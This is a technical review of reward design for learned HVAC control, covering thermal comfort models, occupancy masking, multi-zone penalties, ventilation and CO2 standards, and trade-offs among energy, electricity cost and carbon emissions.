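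Measuring the room inputs also requires equipment that most buildings lack, such as a globe thermometer for radiant heat and an anemometer for air speed. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* uses a temperature band instead, citing missing sensors as the reason.

With all the PMV inputs available, a controller can substitute one for another. At 27 °C and 60% humidity, a seated person in summer clothes has a PMV of 0.77 in nearly still air and 0.44 at 0.3 m/s, which lowers the predicted dissatisfaction from about 17% to 9% without extra cooling. The learned controller in *HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning* (2024) did this by raising the supply air speed, which kept PMV the same at a higher room temperature. Compared with learned control of supply temperature alone, it saved 6.16% more in energy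 cost and scored 15.15% better on comfort. But air speed at the vent differs from air speed at each person's neck, so someone sitting under the vent may feel a draft even as the computed PMV improves.

PMV also predicts the average response of a large group in steady conditions. Its predictions are often poor in real buildings, where people adjust their clothing, move between rooms and differ from one another. A prediction that 10% of occupants will be dissatisfied means about 20 people in an office of 200, but in a house with two residents it could mean that both are content or that one is cold all winter.

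### Targets that follow the weather

People who have lived through a week of heat tend to accept a warmer room. The adaptive comfort model builds this into the target. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give it as

T_n = 0.31·T_rm + 17.8,

where T_n is the neutral indoor temperature and T_rm is a running mean of the outdoor temperature, both in °C. The conventional alternative is a fixed 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. The two agree in summer when the running mean is 20 °C. At 30 °C the adaptive target is 27.1 °C, about three degrees warmer than the fixed one, and the cooling plant does correspondingly less work.

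In a reward, T_n replaces the center of the band. The controller needs only an indoor thermometer and a record of outdoor temperatures. The formula accounts for clothing indirectly, since people dress for the weather, but not for humidity, air speed, radiant heat or individual differences.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite savings of 30 to 50% from occupancy-driven thermostats built on adaptive principles, even in air-conditioned buildings. But the comfort standard ASHRAE 55 limits the adaptive model to naturally ventilated spaces where occupants control the windows. People in a sealed office have fewer ways to adapt, so some of the savings could come from making them less comfortable, which the reward would not reflect.

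### Models of one person

A designer can also learn each person's thermal preferences by asking them. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used a public dataset from 14 people who wore sensors during daily life and voted on whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. The sensors recorded heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and the temperature close to the body, and a nearby weather station recorded outdoor conditions. For each person, the team trained three types of model on the first 70% of the record, chose one using the next 10%, and tested it on the last 20%.

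The model's output became the reward:

R = w_c·p − w_a·|a| − w_s·(1 if the action changed) − w_e·E.

Here p is the predicted probability that the person would want no further change, a is a temperature adjustment from −5 to +5, and E is a stand-in for energy use. The remaining terms discourage large or frequent adjustments.

The models averaged about 70% accuracy, ranging from 39% to 93% between people. The highest accuracy came from a model with a Cohen's kappa of zero, meaning its predictions matched the person's votes no more often than chance would produce given how often each answer occurs. Both scores are consistent with a model that always predicts "no change" for a person who nearly always votes that way.

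The same pattern appeared in control, where Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action, chose "no change" about 98% of the time. It matched the recorded votes in 69% of cases, with a kappa slightly below zero. A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network for the same estimates, matched only 38 to 44% but was better at detecting when someone wanted a change. Q-learning had the higher accuracy because most votes were for no change, but a comfort controller is meant to respond to the minority of votes that ask for one.

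Ihianle and colleagues trained their controller without a room to control. Their dataset contained no indoor temperatures, thermostat settings or power readings, so each action shifted a substitute temperature, and a model of the individual occupant estimated the resulting comfort. The same model supplied both the reward and the comfort score used in the evaluation. If its estimates are wrong for someone, training pushes the controller to exploit the error, and the evaluation counts the result as comfort.

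A personal model can in principle reflect everything that affects the person wearing the sensor, including clothing, through its effect on skin temperature. It does not determine how to set the air temperature in a room shared by people with different preferences.

### Empty rooms and wrong schedules

Nobody is uncomfortable in an empty room, so many rewards multiply the discomfort of each zone by an occupancy mask:

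masked discomfort = o_z(t) · c_z(t),

where o_z(t) is 1 when zone z is occupied and 0 when it is empty. With the mask at zero, the controller can let the temperature drift as far as it likes. Designers who want to protect pipes or avoid a long recovery need a separate limit. Liebeskind and colleagues got a similar effect by widening the band when the family was out.

The mask depends on an accurate schedule. Suppose the band in that house is 22.5 ± 1 °C when the family is home and 22.5 ± 5 °C when they are out, and the schedule has them returning at 20:00. If they come home at 18:00 one winter evening and the house is at 17.5 °C, they could spend two hours 4 K below their lower limit, a violation of 8 K h minus whatever the preheating for 20:00 recovers. The log would omit this violation because the same schedule masks both the reward and the comfort report. For comparison, MPC at the largest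 soft weight recorded 6.5 K h over a two-week episode.

The opposite error, heating an empty house that the schedule marks as occupied, shows up in metered electricity use. An operator reviewing the logs would therefore notice wasted heat more easily than a cold house on the occupants' return.

Live occupancy sensors only partly solve the problem. Motion detectors can miss people sitting still. Floor heating also takes hours to warm a room, so waiting for a sensor to detect someone is too late to have the room ready. Shi and Jones avoided schedules in their Swiss trial by treating the rooms as always occupied, which gives up the savings from empty hours.

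Leaving out an occupancy mask can also distort comparisons. In the eight-zone simulation of *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, the rule-based controller lets unoccupied zones cool to 18 °C or warm to 27 °C. The comfort score applies the 20–26 °C band at all hours, so every deliberate setback would count as a violation. This may account for part of the rule-based controller's 46.6% violation rate, which is the baseline for the study's claim of 67% fewer violations.

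### One cold zone among ten

The reward for a building with many zones has to combine discomfort across them, and most rewards add or average it. The average deviation is 0.4 K if one zone of ten is 4 K too cold and the other nine are at the right temperature, and it is also 0.4 K if all ten zones are 0.4 K too cold.

| Way of combining the zones | One zone 4 K too cold | Ten zones 0.4 K too cold |
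|---|---|---|
| Average of linear penalties | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average of squared penalties | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Penalty of the worst zone | 4 | 0.4 |
| Average predicted dissatisfaction | 6.5% | 5.2% |

The linear average cannot tell the two buildings apart, although most people in the second would notice nothing. The squared average makes the first building ten times worse. Averaged dissatisfaction hardly separates them, because the nine comfortable zones each contribute the formula's minimum of 5%. (That row assumes the target is each zone's neutral temperature and that PMV falls by about 0.21 per degree, which the equation gives for a seated person in winter clothes.)

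Averaging violations across zones also lowers the penalty for discomfort in each zone. At $3 per kelvin-hour of average violation, a kelvin-hour in one zone of ten adds $0.30. This equals the shadow price in the cold-evening example, so a controller would leave cold any zone that costs more to heat than the room in that example, most likely a corner room with old windows. With the squared penalty at ρ = 3, the temperature shortfall under the cheapest policy grows from 0.05 K in a single room to 0.5 K in each of ten.

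Squaring, however, barely penalizes small deviations and lets one zone dominate the score. If a stuck valve or faulty sensor causes the 4 K deviation, the controller may raise the water temperature for the whole building and overheat nine zones in a failed attempt to correct the tenth.

In the eight-zone simulation, the SAC policy's reward added the linear penalties of all eight zones, and comfort varied widely between them. The policy saved 27.6% of the energy, but the median zone accumulated 4,513 K h of violation over the year and Zone 6 accumulated 10,713 K h, an average of 1.2 K outside the band. The PPO policy saved only 2.4%, and its median zone accumulated 615 K h. Zone 6 is a 16 m² space with eight occupants, so it heats up quickly, and the study attributes its violations to SAC's failure to anticipate this. The reward also underweighted Zone 6 relative to its occupancy, since the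 zone holds 23% of the building's occupants but carries one-eighth of the comfort weight. Weighting each zone by its number of occupants would correct that.

A house in Madrid had a milder version of the problem. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a policy on a detailed EnergyPlus model of an occupied three-storey home. Every 30 minutes the policy sets the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and the valve of each floor-heating circuit. The reward uses the average band violation C̄ across the zones:

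r = −ω·λ_P·P/√(1 + C̄) − (1 − ω)·λ_C·C̄,

where P is the heat pump's power, ω the weight on energy, and the two λ terms are scaling factors. Dividing by √(1 + C̄) makes electricity cheaper when rooms are uncomfortable, so that the controller spends more to fix them.

Over a simulated winter, the rooms stayed within their temperature bands most of the time, but Bedroom 1 fell up to 2 °C below its lower limit in the coldest months. The paper describes seven heated zones, although a caption gives thirteen. With seven zones, a 2 °C shortfall in that bedroom alone makes C̄ equal to 0.29, which cuts the effective price of electricity by 12%. If all seven zones were 2 °C too cold, the cut would be 42%. The mechanism meant to protect comfort is therefore weakest when only one room is too cold. It also makes electricity effectively cheaper after rooms get cold than before, which discourages preheating.

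### Weights chosen by trial

Manjavacas and colleagues weighted energy and comfort equally in a pilot study, then raised ω to 0.75 for the real house after several preliminary tests. Such tuning by trial is common practice. Liebeskind and colleagues support this point by citing Togashi's 2025 review of reward design, which found 68 reward structures in 79 studies. The 68 are formulas, so the figure does not show how many studies tuned by trial. *Building2Building* cites the same review for the point that researchers often tune the weights by hand, since the size of the energy term changes with the building and its equipment.

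Nearly every study uses its own comfort formula, so comfort results from different papers rarely measure the same thing. Even within one study, the ranking of control strategies can depend on the energy weight. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* trained a policy with an energy weight of 0.1 and then recomputed its reward at other weights. Above a certain weight, the default strategy scored better than the trained policy.

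### Asking the occupants

Manjavacas and colleagues ran their controller in the Madrid house from 24 March to 5 April 2026, without retraining it there. The residents set the comfort band for each zone and mostly left it alone. The researchers report only minor violations, with brief peaks less than 1 °C above the limit in a bathroom and dressing area, but also that temperatures frequently approached or exceeded the upper limit. At those times the valves were shut and sunlight was heating the rooms, which a heating system cannot prevent. The trial had no conventional controller for comparison, and it did not include the cold weather that caused trouble in Bedroom 1.

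Manjavacas and colleagues report room temperatures but no survey of residents' comfort. Thermostat adjustments could stand in for a survey, but they are hard to interpret because floor heating responds slowly, and the team warns that people who feel no change may turn the setting again. The team advised residents about the delay but found it hard to get them to follow the advice consistently. Treating each adjustment as a separate complaint could therefore record one complaint several times, even after the heating had begun to respond.

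Occupants can report discomfort that temperature measurements don't show. In the Indiana RL trial, a temperature penalty could have matched at most one of the occupants' three discomfort reports. Three reports from one household are too few to estimate how often a temperature penalty would fail to reflect discomfort, and an occupant who doesn't complain may still be cold. In the Swiss trial, residents' feedback also set the lower limit of the controller's temperature band.

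*Reinforcement learning for control and optimization* (2025), a review of learned control in real buildings, notes that long-term studies are lacking and that studies tend to test only heating or only cooling.

Temperature may not be the main complaint. In a survey of two non-residential buildings in Norway, cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, the most important influences on comfort were poor air quality and lack of natural light, each rated 9 out of 10, followed by uncomfortable temperature at 8.

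## Ventilation and indoor air quality

Poor air quality topped that Norwegian survey, but none of the comfort formulas above accounts for it. A room at 22 °C gets the same score whether its air came in from outdoors five minutes ago or has been recirculating since morning.

### Why closing the damper pays

At the Canadian college, cutting the share of outdoor air from 20% to 5% on a freezing day would raise the temperature of the air reaching the heating coil from 16.8 to about 20 °C, so the air would need much less heating. Warming 10 liters of outdoor air per second, a typical supply for one person, from 0 to 21 °C takes about 250 W. A class of 30 needs 7.6 kW, and halving the outdoor airflow saves 3.8 kW without changing the thermostat reading.

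Humid summer air needs more cooling because the cooling coil also has to condense water out of it. If the outdoor air is at 35 °C, the room is at 26 °C, and the relative humidity is 50% in both, the same 10 L/s takes about 110 W of cooling to lower its temperature and 220 W to remove the moisture.

A controller rewarded only for saving energy and holding temperature therefore gains by closing the outdoor-air damper on cold and hot days. On mild days it gains by opening the damper, because cool outdoor air reduces the chiller's load. Engineers call this free cooling, and the damper control that exploits it an economizer. Under such a reward, indoor air quality would depend on the weather.

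### From airflow to carbon dioxide

Engineers usually judge ventilation by carbon dioxide (CO₂), which people breathe out at a fairly steady rate. The concentration stops rising once outdoor air carries CO₂ away as fast as the occupants add it, and it then equals

C_in = C_out + G/Q,

where C_out is the outdoor concentration, G the CO₂ each person emits and Q the outdoor airflow per person. Take G as 0.0052 L/s and C_out as 420 parts per million (ppm). At 10 L/s per person, G/Q is 520 ppm and the room settles at 940 ppm. At 5 L/s it settles at 1,460 ppm.

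CO₂ in a large room can take hours to reach a steady concentration. An office with five people per 100 m² and a 3-meter ceiling holds 60 m³ of air per person, so with 5 L/s of outdoor air per person, the concentration after a four-hour morning is only about 1,150 ppm. A controller with a limit of 1,200 ppm would record no violation that morning. The engineering society ASHRAE (2025) warns in its position document on indoor CO₂ that a reading taken before the concentration settles makes ventilation look better than it is.

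Buildings with several zones are harder to ventilate efficiently because much of the air supplied to each room is recirculated. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Control in Commercial Buildings* (2020) models the CO₂ concentration of the supply air as a weighted average of the concentrations in outdoor and return air. With 20% outdoor air at 420 ppm and return air at 900 ppm, every room receives air at about 800 ppm. Opening a crowded room's own damper therefore helps only a little, and the central damper has to bring in more outdoor air for all the rooms to help one.

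### What ASHRAE Standard 62.1 requires

ASHRAE's Standard 62.1 sets minimum ventilation rates for offices, schools, shops and similar buildings. An ASHRAE fact sheet lists three ways to comply: a table of prescribed rates, a performance route based on air quality, and a procedure for natural ventilation. The prescribed outdoor airflow for a zone is

V = R_p·P + R_a·A,

where P is the number of people and A the floor area. The first term dilutes what people give off, and the second dilutes what the building gives off. For offices R_p is 2.5 L/s per person and R_a is 0.3 L/s per square meter. A 100 m² office with five people needs 12.5 + 30 = 42.5 L/s, or 8.5 L/s each.

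The standard lets a controller reduce the airflow as people leave, a practice called demand-controlled ventilation. An addendum to the 2022 edition (ASHRAE, 2023) specifies how to do this with CO₂ sensors. The airflow may not fall below the area term while the zone is in its occupied mode, and the CO₂ level in an office may not exceed the outdoor level by more than 600 ppm. If a sensor fails, the system must supply the airflow required for a full room. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) now lists a 2025 edition of the standard.

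The area term matters most when few people are present. With one person in the 100 m² office, the standard requires 32.5 L/s. A controller that only had to keep CO₂ below 1,000 ppm could supply 9 L/s, about a quarter of that, and the CO₂ reading would not reveal the shortfall.

ASHRAE Standard 62.1 does not limit CO₂ to 1,000 ppm, though many engineers believe it does. The 1989 edition contained that figure, and ASHRAE dropped it because people misread it. Japan has had a 1,000 ppm limit since 1970. In rooms that meet the current ASHRAE ventilation rates, steady-state CO₂ can range from about 1,000 ppm in offices to above 2,500 ppm in conference rooms.

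### What carbon dioxide misses

The 1,000 ppm CO₂ figure goes back to research on body odor. People give off odors and CO₂ in roughly constant proportion, so CO₂ indicates the level of body odor. ASHRAE says that CO₂ is not an overall indicator of air quality, because the levels of many contaminants do not depend on how many people are in the room. Furniture and building materials release chemicals even when a room is empty, and particles enter from outdoors. A controller that increases ventilation on a smoky day lowers CO₂ but brings in more smoke.

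Infection risk is only loosely related to CO₂ concentration. More outdoor air dilutes both CO₂ and airborne virus, but filters remove infectious particles and leave CO₂ unchanged, according to an ASHRAE policy brief. The amount of virus in the air also depends on who is ill. Demand-controlled ventilation reduces airflow when a room is half empty, even if one of the remaining people is infectious, and several organizations advised switching it off or lowering its set points during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2023 addendum prohibits CO₂-based control in health-care rooms and in science laboratories, where the work can release contaminants.

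A CO₂ term therefore restores only part of what an energy-only reward leaves out.

### Pricing carbon dioxide in the reward

In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) simulated a four-zone Tokyo office over five summer weekdays. The controller set the outdoor-air damper, four zone dampers, the chilled-water valve and the fan speed every five minutes. The team trained one policy with TD3, a relative of DDPG, on weather from the previous July.

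Each minute, the controller's reward falls by 0.2 for each kilowatt of power used and by a CO₂ penalty based on the zone with the highest CO₂ level. The penalty is close to zero below 950 ppm, 0.25 at 1,000 ppm and about 0.5 from 1,050 ppm. Above 1,100 ppm, it increases by a further 10. The penalty below 1,100 ppm is equivalent to at most 2.5 kW and the increase above it to 50 kW, in a system that averages about 8 kW.

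By a rough estimate, even the lower penalty could be enough. At the humid conditions used above, cooling this building's entire outdoor-air supply takes about 3 kW of chiller power. Cutting the supply by a tenth would save 0.3 kW and raise CO₂ by about 60 ppm. Near the limit, that increase would add a penalty equivalent to more than 1 kW. Because the weight is above the shadow price, the penalty should act much like a limit.

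Shioda and colleagues compared the policy with a rule-based controller that they adapted from ASHRAE Guideline 36 by adding a CO₂ loop with a 950 ppm target. They also tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which received the sensor readings and limits as text and had no training on the building.

| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Outdoor air (tonnes) | Occupied time at or below 1,000 ppm | Highest CO₂ (ppm) |
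|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 417.2 | 69.4 | 97.3% | 1,083 |
| TD3 policy | 398.6 | 73.5 | 99.98% | 1,007 |
| GPT-5 | 388.2 | 64.0 | 94.95% | 1,033 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 440.7 | 72.1 | 88.2% | 1,201 |

The TD3 policy used 4.5% less electricity than the rules while bringing in 5.9% more outdoor air and keeping temperatures in their band more of the time. Most of the saving came from the fan, whose consumption fell from 68.3 to 58.0 kWh. On the day the team examined closely, the policy kept at least one zone damper nearly fully open, which reduced the resistance on the fan. This supports the claim that learned ventilation can improve the air and save energy, since the rules wasted enough fan power to offset the energy needed for the extra outdoor air. The result comes from five days in one season, in an emulator that the team did not calibrate to any real building.

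GPT-5 saved more electricity, 6.9%, but brought in 7.8% less outdoor air than the rule-based controller. In early runs, when the prompt gave only a 1,000 ppm target, it kept CO₂ near 900 ppm. Shioda and colleagues then added an upper limit of 1,050 ppm, and in the evaluation GPT-5 stayed under that limit but exceeded 1,000 ppm about 5% of the time. They say the CO₂ settings may partly explain the lower airflow, but they did not test this separately. GPT-5's violations were shallower than the rule-based controller's, with 53 ppm-hours above 1,000 ppm against 125.

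The smaller model had the same limits in its prompt but often broke them. In one log, recorded after further training had failed to improve it, the model considered an almost closed outdoor-air damper, wrote that it had no model of the building's dynamics, and then wrote "We'll assume it's okay." Whether a model keeps to a limit stated in its prompt depends on how well it can predict the effects of its commands.

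### A minimum outside the controller's reach

*A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) leaves air quality out of the reward and enforces it with a fixed rule. The policy, trained with PPO, sets the total airflow using only the room temperature and its distance from 22 °C, and its reward is minus the square of that distance. The rule calculates the outdoor air needed to keep CO₂ at 1,000 ppm and overrides the policy if it sets less, so even a badly trained policy cannot turn the fan off to save energy.

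In a simulation of one warm day in a hall with 70 to 150 people, an on/off thermostat let CO₂ climb above 1,300 ppm because ventilation stopped whenever the room was cool enough for the fan to shut off. A PID controller kept CO₂ around 920 ppm, and a PPO policy with a constant 50% share of outdoor air kept it below 910 ppm. All three removed almost the same amount of heat through the cooling coil, between 2,760 and 2,776 kWh. Adding a CO₂ rule and an economizer to the PPO policy reduced this to 2,609 kWh, about 6% less than with the thermostat. These figures exclude the fan's electricity.

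Damavandi and colleagues claim that this last controller gave the lowest CO₂, but their results show about 1,000 ppm, higher than with the PID controller or the plain policy. Some of the energy saving therefore came from letting CO₂ rise closer to the limit. The reward has no energy term, so the saving also came from the hand-written rules, not from anything the policy learned about energy.

Wrong assumptions or sensor errors can make a ventilation minimum inaccurate. The rule in this simulation used the exact number of people present, but it assumed that each person emits 0.01 L/s of CO₂, almost twice the figure used above, so it supplied 16.7 L/s per person. If each person emits 0.0052 L/s, that airflow would leave the hall near 710 ppm and is about twice what the rule's own limit requires. The 2023 addendum allows CO₂ sensors an error of 75 ppm either way, so a controller that holds the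 reading at exactly 1,000 ppm could be supplying anywhere from 8 to 10 L/s per person.

A fixed ventilation minimum protects occupants from a poorly trained policy better than a penalty does. The penalty in the Tokyo study let the policy look for ways to ventilate all four zones with less energy, which a minimum set for the whole building doesn't encourage. A designer can use both, setting a minimum the policy cannot override and using the penalty to guide ventilation above it. Neither study trained the same controller without its air-quality term or rule, so neither measured how much extra energy good air quality requires or how far CO₂ would rise without that term or rule.

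### Leaving air quality out

Some benchmarks do not measure air quality. In the 23-zone building used by *C-MORL* (2024), the objectives are energy cost, distance from the occupants' chosen temperatures, and how sharply power use changes. Leaving out air quality does little harm there because the controller sets only the heating supplied to each zone, not the outdoor air. If it also set the outdoor air, the same reward would favor closing the damper on every cold day.

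Evaluations can have the same gap. *ThermoLLM* (2026) plots five controllers by energy use and by how often PMV leaves its acceptable range. On such a plot, a controller that could cut outdoor air would appear to perform better by doing so. BOPTEST does report an air-quality indicator, which makes such a cut visible.

### What people lose when ventilation falls

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that raise CO₂ alone. In *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?* (2012), Satish, Mendell and colleagues exposed 22 people to 600, 1,000 and 2,500 ppm in an office-like chamber, in three 2.5-hour sessions on one day. ASHRAE counts it among six studies that linked levels around 1,000 ppm to worse cognitive performance. In another of the six, *Associations of Cognitive Function Scores with Carbon Dioxide* (Allen and colleagues, 2016), scores were 15% lower at about 945 ppm than on the best-ventilated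 days, and 50% lower at about 1,400 ppm. Ventilation rates of 10 and 5 L/s per person produce levels close to these.

It is hard to believe that carbon dioxide at a level common in meeting rooms halves performance, and other experiments have not reproduced this result. *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition*, a 2019 study of astronaut-like volunteers, found lower scores at 1,200 ppm but not at higher concentrations, whereas a toxic effect normally grows with the dose. Fresh air flowed into the chamber only in the 600 ppm sessions, so body odors and other chemicals could have built up in the rest, but they should have lowered scores at the higher concentrations too. Two further studies found no cognitive effect. ASHRAE calls the evidence inconsistent and says it does not justify changing ventilation standards.

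Closing a damper raises the concentration of everything the occupants and the building give off, so studies of ventilation are more relevant to a controller than the dispute about CO₂ itself. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Ventilation on Intellectual Productivity* pooled five experiments with 3,679 participants and found that people worked faster with more ventilation, by 13.7% in some of its analyses. The improvement in error rates was not statistically significant. The analysis found no sign of publication bias, though five studies are too few for that test to detect much.

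The evidence on illness and absence is observational. ASHRAE cites studies that associate higher indoor CO₂ with headaches and similar symptoms in office workers and with school absence, but gives no effect sizes. The studies did not control for other contaminants, and ASHRAE thinks CO₂ was probably a proxy for poor ventilation.

These effects can outweigh the energy savings even when they are small. At the Indiana electricity price of $0.15 per kWh, with a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, cutting one person's outdoor air from 10 to 5 L/s on a freezing day saves about 0.6 cents an hour. If that person's work costs an employer $30 an hour, a 0.02% loss in productivity cancels the saving. Experimental results range from no loss to many percent, and none of the experiments could detect a loss as small as 0.02%. The operator who pays for heating sees the saving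 on a bill, while the occupants and their employers bear any loss.

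## Energy use, electricity cost and carbon emissions as rival goals

A controller that closes a damper to save energy usually also lowers the electricity bill and the carbon dioxide that power stations emit, so engineers often treat the three savings as one. They can diverge when a controller can choose when a building uses electricity, because the price of a kilowatt-hour and the emissions from generating it change from hour to hour.

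### Three sums over one power trace

Let P_t be the electric power a building draws in step t, Δt the length of the step in hours, p_t the price of a kilowatt-hour at that time, and m_t the grid's carbon intensity, meaning the grams of CO₂ that power stations emit per kilowatt-hour. Then

energy = Σ P_t·Δt

cost = Σ p_t·P_t·Δt

emissions = Σ m_t·P_t·Δt.

If price and carbon intensity never change, cost and emissions are fixed multiples of energy, and all three rank any two policies the same way. If they vary, the rankings can differ. Suppose a house can heat itself in the evening, or store heat overnight and lose some of it before the evening. (The figures are invented.)

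| Choice | Energy | Cost | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in the evening, at $0.30 and 200 g per kWh | 10 kWh | $3.00 | 2.0 kg |
| Store heat overnight, at $0.15 and 300 g per kWh | 12 kWh | $1.80 | 3.6 kg |

Overnight heating costs $1.20 less than evening heating and emits 1.6 kg more carbon. If the reward added a carbon price to the bill, evening heating would become the better choice only above $0.75 per kilogram, or $750 per tonne. *How much can we save?* (2025), a study of flexible commercial and industrial loads, uses a US government estimate of $140 per ton for the damage from emissions. At that price, the extra carbon would cost $0.22, so the controller would still heat overnight.

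Published reward functions include different terms. The default in *SINERGYM* (2024), which describes the Sinergym software, penalizes power use and discomfort but has no price or carbon term, so here it would favor evening heating. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a common form that multiplies power by a time-varying tariff, which would favor overnight heating. The reward in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies energy use by the grid's carbon intensity. Two of the study's simulated buildings lacked carbon data, so it used data from Electricity Maps, an open collection of grid records.

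### Storing heat and cold

Load shifting means moving electricity use to another hour while providing the same service. A controller can heat a building before the price rises (preheating) or cool it before a hot afternoon (precooling), storing the heat or cold in walls, floors and water tanks. Storage usually takes extra energy, because a warmer building loses heat faster. In the example, 12 kWh overnight replaces 10 kWh in the evening, so shifting lowers the bill only if the overnight price is below 10/12 (0.83) of the evening price, or $0.25. It lowers emissions only if the overnight carbon intensity is below 167 g. Precooling at night can recover some of the loss, since chillers run more efficiently when the outdoor air is cool.

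*Optimal dynamic thermal plant control* (2025) optimizes the temperature of the water that a heating plant pipes to many buildings. With a constant price, the best plan kept the water as cool as the limits allowed and needed 8% less energy. With a varying price, the best plan heated the water up to the plant's maximum in cheap hours and lowered its temperature in expensive ones. Both plans drained the stored heat toward the end of the three-day period because the objective gave no value to leftover heat.

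Shifting can also cut emissions when the stored energy is clean. *An Optimal Battery-Free Approach for Emission Reduction by Storing Solar Surplus* (2026) simulated a room that stores spare solar power as heat in its structure. Annual emissions fell by 9.9% with light construction, 25.4% with medium and 24.8% with heavy. The savings were between 7 and 19 kg of CO₂ a year.

### Charges for the highest peak

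Many commercial tariffs also charge for the highest power a customer draws during the billing period:

bill = Σ p_t·P_t·Δt + D·max P_t,

where D is the demand charge per kilowatt. Chapin, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned*, analyzed 1,492 US commercial and industrial tariffs from 2023. In summer the average demand charge was $9.65 per kilowatt and the average energy charge 11.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Exceeding the month's peak by one kilowatt for a single hour therefore costs about as much as 81 kWh.

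Suppose the house in the example is a shop that pays this demand charge, and its heating sets its monthly peak. Storing heat overnight draws 4 kW for three hours, while evening heating draws 2 kW for five. Storing heat on 30 nights saves $36 and adds $19.30 to the demand charge. Storing it on only one cold night saves $1.20 and adds the same $19.30. Whether to store heat tonight therefore depends on how the shop will be heated for the rest of the month.

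A reward can include the peak charge step by step, by subtracting D times the increase whenever power exceeds the highest value so far. These penalties add up to D times the final peak. The controller then needs the running peak as an input. It also needs a long horizon, or it will go too far to avoid an early peak that a colder day later in the month would have reached anyway. Mulayim and colleagues used a smaller daily charge, which suited their one-day planner but only approximates the monthly bill.

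Demand charges also make the lowest-carbon schedule expensive. In *How much can we save?*, the optimizer often put all of a flexible load's consumption into a single time step, either the cheapest or the cleanest, so minimizing emissions alone led to a high demand charge. A schedule that achieved 90% of the possible emissions savings raised the electricity cost by only 20%.

Some customers have little reason to shift their electricity use to other times of day. About 40% of the tariffs that Chapin and colleagues analyzed had no charges that varied within the day. Across all the tariffs, the highest energy charge averaged 1.43 times the lowest. A store that returns 83% of its energy breaks even only if the highest charge is more than 1.2 times the lowest.

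### Average or marginal emissions

The carbon intensity m_t can be either an average or a marginal emission factor. The average factor is the total emissions of a region's generators divided by the electricity they produce. The marginal factor is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the generator that would supply any additional demand. In 2023, the marginal factors that Chapin and colleagues calculated were, on average, 50% higher than the average factors.

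The choice between average and marginal emission factors can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the 200 and 300 g in the example are averages, and that the generator responding to extra demand emits 600 g per kilowatt-hour in the evening and 400 g overnight. Evening heating then adds 6.0 kg of emissions and overnight heating adds 4.8 kg, so overnight heating, which looked worse for the climate when using averages, is better.

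The case for using marginal rather than average emission factors in a controller is stronger, because shifting load changes consumption and marginal factors measure the effect of such a change. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026), which moves computing work between regions, cites the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard, in support of this view. *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (2025) compares two versions of a small model grid, with average carbon intensities of 0.913 and 0.4. Cutting demand can reduce emissions more in the grid with the lower average, because the generator that reduces its output may emit much more per unit of electricity than the others.

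Average factors suit annual accounts better than marginal factors. If every customer used marginal factors 50% above the average, their totals would show 50% more CO₂ than the power stations emitted. Marginal factors are also harder to establish, because analysts must infer which generator would have responded to a change in demand. Chapin and colleagues used regression to estimate one value for each hour of the day in each month and region, so their estimates could not show what happened on a particular evening.

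A marginal factor also applies only to small changes in load. If thousands of buildings move their heating to the same hour, a different generator may respond. In the model grid, flexible loads affect generators in an order unrelated to how much each generator emits, which limits what carbon-aware shifting can achieve. *LACE-S* (2026) simulated moving loads between locations on a grid under 1,000 demand profiles. Under many of these profiles, following any of three existing emission metrics led to higher emissions than leaving the loads alone.

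The distinction between average and marginal emission factors also weakens the main finding of Chapin and colleagues. They found that, on average, tariffs were high when average emission factors were low, and concluded that a flexible customer who follows retail prices is more likely to raise grid emissions than to lower them. But by their own definitions, flexible operation calls for marginal factors, so whether following a retail tariff raises emissions is still open. Day-ahead wholesale prices, which they did compare with marginal factors, mostly rose and fell with those factors.

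### The reward in Google's building simulator

Google's open-source building simulator, sbsim, puts all three concerns of an operator into one reward. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, call it the 3C reward, for comfort, cost and carbon. With the default weights it is

r = 0.2·C₁ − 0.4·C₂ − 0.4·C₃.

C₁ is zero when every occupied zone is within its temperature limits and falls toward −1 as zones move outside those limits. With its occupancy mask, C₁ is also zero whenever the building is empty. C₂ is the cost of the energy used in a step divided by the cost of running the plant at full capacity, and C₃ is the same ratio for carbon emissions.

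Because C₁ cannot fall below −1, discomfort reduces the reward by at most 0.2 per step, while running the plant at full capacity reduces it by 0.8. If keeping people comfortable raises both electricity cost and carbon emissions by more than a quarter of their full-capacity levels, the controller earns a higher reward by leaving them uncomfortable.

Dividing by full capacity also removes much of the tariff's effect, because the published formula calculates the cost at full capacity using prices from the same moment. In an all-electric building, the price cancels and C₂ equals the fraction of capacity in use. Carbon intensity cancels from C₃ in the same way. Both terms then measure energy, so the reward would favor evening heating in the example despite the higher bill. If the building also has a gas boiler, the cancellation is only partial. With equal gas and electric capacity and gas at $0.05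 per kilowatt-hour, doubling the electricity price from $0.15 to $0.30 raises the penalty on electricity by only 14%.

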